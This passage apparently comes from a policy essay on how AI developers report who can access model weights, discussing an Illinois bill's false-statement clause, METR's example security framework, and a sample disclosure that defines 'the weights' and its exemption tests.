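The engrossed Illinois text bars a large developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about how it follows its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If nothing defined "the weights", a developer that reported 20 people with access and left out the 150 using a 4-bit copy might rely on that exception. A written coverage rule would make that defence much harder.

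METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which the AI evaluation organisation wrote for a hypothetical developer, draws mainly on the EU code. Its security measures apply to "unreleased model weights", a phrase that developers and lawmakers also use. An access claim in that style might read:

> Only 20 authorised employees can access the company's unreleased frontier model weights.

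With the same numbers, a developer that used "descent with exemptions" and extended it to in-house students could write:

> On 1 October 2026, 220 people could read, run or copy the weights of Model X. "The weights" means Model X's parameters, every file the company has made from them at any precision, including checkpoints, adapters and merged models, and any model the company has trained on Model X's answers. It does not include models that other organisations train on those answers. The company exempts a file only after showing that it scores more than 5 points below Model X on every hazard evaluation, and that restoring the lost capability would cost at least a tenth as much as bringing the best public model to Model X's level. It has exempted one early checkpoint, which 30 more people can open. An independent auditor has searched the company's storage for unlisted files and repeated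 both tests on the checkpoint.
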